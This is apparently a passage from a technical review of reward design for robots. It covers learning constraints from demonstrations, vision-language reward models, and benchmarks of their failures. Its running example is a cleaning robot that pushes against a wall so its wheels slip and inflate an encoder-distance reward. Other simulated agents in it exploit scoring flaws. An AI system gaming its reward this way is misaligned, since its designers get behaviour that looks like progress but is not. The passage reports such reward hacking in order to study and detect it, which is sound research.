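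In their model, an expert never follows a forbidden run and follows an allowed one with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the run's return. Suppose ten demonstrations each show the cleaning robot driving back and forth for 150 m of encoder distance, while pushing against the wall would have earned 180 m. With β at 0.1 per metre, an expert free to push would push about 20 times as often as it drove. The chance of seeing ten driving runs would then be less than one in a trillion, so the learner should conclude that pushing is forbidden, even though no demonstration shows a robot at the wall.

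To make this comparison, the learner trains a policy on the written reward and increasingly forbids whatever appears in the policy's runs but not in the expert's. It then repeats the process with the new constraints. An added term favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a track where an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. Without constraints, the agent stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert, who went round the track. With the inferred constraints, the agent performed as well as the expert. The method also worked for two simulated walking robots that could move more easily backwards, into an area the expert avoided. Constraints learned with one of them, a four-legged "ant", also worked for an ant with two disabled legs and for a simple robot with a different task.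 The constraints from two comparison methods forbade too much, and the new robots did worse with them than with no constraints.

All of this depends on a simulator in which the wheels slip. If the simulated wheels stall, pushing earns only 3 m, and any sensible expert would drive whether or not pushing was forbidden. The ten demonstrations then give no evidence about whether pushing is forbidden, and the learner has no pushing runs of its own to compare them with. A robot that continued to train on a real wet floor could still learn to push.

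Demonstrations of good cleaning also give a robot little help once it is stuck, because an expert who never gets stuck doesn't show how to get free. If the expert cleans along the skirting board, the learned constraints must also allow contact with the wall. Anwar and colleagues' constraints depend only on the current state and action, so they could not forbid ten seconds of contact, as a hand-written limit could, unless the state included a timer or the robot's true speed.

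The derivation also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. A floor that is wet in patches would violate this assumption unless the state included where the floor was wet. The method handles only absolute prohibitions, so it cannot learn that a little slipping is acceptable.

### Models that write or judge rewards

Demonstrations and comparisons still take people's time for every task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pre-trained models to judge robots. It also mentions a related approach in which a language model writes the reward as program code, as in systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward. Before any training, a designer can read this code and calculate the reward it would give for a staged run at the wall. The language model may well write code that accounts for wheel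 slip, but that code still needs a sensor that detects the slip.

Robometer is a model that scores images of a robot against an instruction. With a good view of the room, a model like this could in principle detect that the cleaning robot has stopped moving, even if nobody had mentioned walls.

The wording of the instruction can affect the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies cases in which paraphrasing the instruction leads to a contradictory reward for the same robot movement. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) adjusts the instruction before training until the reward model recognises success more accurately in a small set of demonstrations. If none of the demonstrations shows a stuck robot, though, there is no reason to expect the adjustment to make the model better at recognising one.

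Scores can also be unreliable from one moment to the next. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) points out that general vision-language models are not built to give smooth, calibrated scores for consecutive robot states. Its method instead learns a potential-based shaping reward from a few demonstrations, but this kind of shaping cannot correct a fault in the reward it is added to.

### The shortage of failures

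Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models for robots are too optimistic because they learn mostly from successful runs. Laboratories collect demonstrations for robots to imitate, so they often filter out failures, and deliberately producing new failures takes time and can damage hardware.

They tested three models. ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them that stand in for failures. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score a video frame by frame. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on estimates of task progress. The test videos came from RoboArena, a project where people at several sites run robots on everyday tasks and score each run from 0 to 100.

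Tian and colleagues checked whether the models ranked pairs of runs of the same task in the same order as the human evaluator had. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 72 to 77% for picking up and placing objects, in the low-to-mid 60s for turning objects to a new position or pouring, and 52 to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been instructed not to hit, yet all three models still gave high rewards. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. These rewards tracked apparent progress, much as the wall robot's encoder tracks wheel rotation.

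Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions alone helped little. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, accuracy improved only when the examples also showed how the reward should change over time, and then by about 10%. The team obtained these rewards by having GVL score a pair of runs ten times and keeping scores that agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the same tasks that GVL then judged, so the gain might be smaller for a new kind of failure.

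They mainly propose that companies and laboratories publish the failures they already record. They also want better ways to simulate failures, more shared sites for testing real robots, and benchmarks in which people label the reward throughout a run.

Some researchers think the main problem is missing sensors, such as touch and force. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the runs accurately without them. This seems right for video of the wall robot, since a viewer doesn't need a force sensor to see that the robot isn't moving. Other researchers would rather have the model estimate its own uncertainty. Tian and colleagues answer that successful runs alone can't show how often a model scores failures as successes.

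### Evidence from newer reward models

*RoboReward* (2026) suggests that designers can make many of the failure examples they need from videos of successes. It pairs a successful video with an instruction that the robot did not carry out, or cuts the video off before the robot finishes. Its two models ranked first and fourth of 22 on its own benchmark, ahead of much larger general models. Real robots trained on scores from the larger one succeeded more often than those trained on scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and came much closer to the results of training on human rewards.

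This is only partial evidence against the claim that good reward models need large new collections of real failures. Liang and colleagues note that RoboReward's training data also include real failures from RoboArena. Artificial failures are also limited to what their makers thought of. For example, a cleaning video that stops early shows an unfinished floor but not wheels spinning against a wall.

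Liang and colleagues also tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled with what the robot had achieved at each moment. The table compares five evaluators with a clock that gives later moments higher scores, whatever the video shows. The first two columns are correlations, with a maximum of 1. The last two concern moments when the robot lost progress, for example by dropping an object.

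| Evaluator | Agreement with elapsed time in successful runs | Agreement with how complete each run was | Losses detected | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | None reported |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

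Researchers often test reward models by checking that the score rises over time in successful videos. A score that only counts elapsed time passes this test perfectly, so a high result is weak evidence that a model can detect failure. About nine in ten of the labelled changes were gains, so a model that always reports progress is right most of the time.

The better evaluators are still useful for ranking whole runs. When GPT-6.1 Sol or Flora-Rewarder scored the runs for each task, the run with the highest final score was the most complete at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a run chosen at random. A designer could use such a model to discard bad training runs. Using its scores to reward a robot at every step is riskier, because the robot will learn to exploit errors in them.

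Another of Liang and colleagues' tests is closer to the wall example, because a robot stuck at a wall usually loses no progress. They collected runs in which a robot made the right movements without the intended effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that didn't flip, and analysed them together with runs that broke the instruction, for example by using the wrong object. Robometer, Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol gave few of these failed runs a final score as high as a typical complete run's, but VLAC-Cut and two other models did so for at least half.

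VLAC-Cut's result also complicates Tian and colleagues' argument, because its training included failures, setbacks and recoveries. Robometer learned from over a million runs, including failures, yet training on its scores made an arm open the wrong drawer more often. Luo and colleagues found the same with the larger RoboReward model. Training on its scores raised success by 5.9 percentage points but raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. They recommend training reward models on examples of the right action applied to the wrong object. The kind of failure in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the number of failures. For the cleaning robot, a few clips of wheels slipping at a wall would probably help more than thousands of clips of dropped cups.

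Even a model with the right examples needs camera views that show what happened. In Liang and colleagues' collection, over a third of single camera views did not fully show whether the robot had done the task. None of the evaluators could indicate that evidence was missing, and most still indicated progress when comparing two images that showed nothing of the task. A front camera pressed against a blank wall could produce such images. Additional cameras helped the models that accept each view separately, so adding an overhead camera might help more than using a larger reward model.

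A designer can look for some of these errors before training. Luo and colleagues turned the comparison behind their stacking prediction into a general check. A person or the simulator first labels the starting policy's failures. If a suspected failure scores higher on average than the runs it could replace, the designer should distrust the reward. The check was correct in all nine of their main studies, and in seven of them it was done before training began. It took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for training a policy once.

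The same comparison works on the encoder reward. In the 1,000-second trial run, each second of slipping earned 0.3 m, while the average second earned 0.25 m, so the designer could have spotted the problem with this check. But the check needs at least one example of the failure, and a trial on a dry floor would have contained no slipping.
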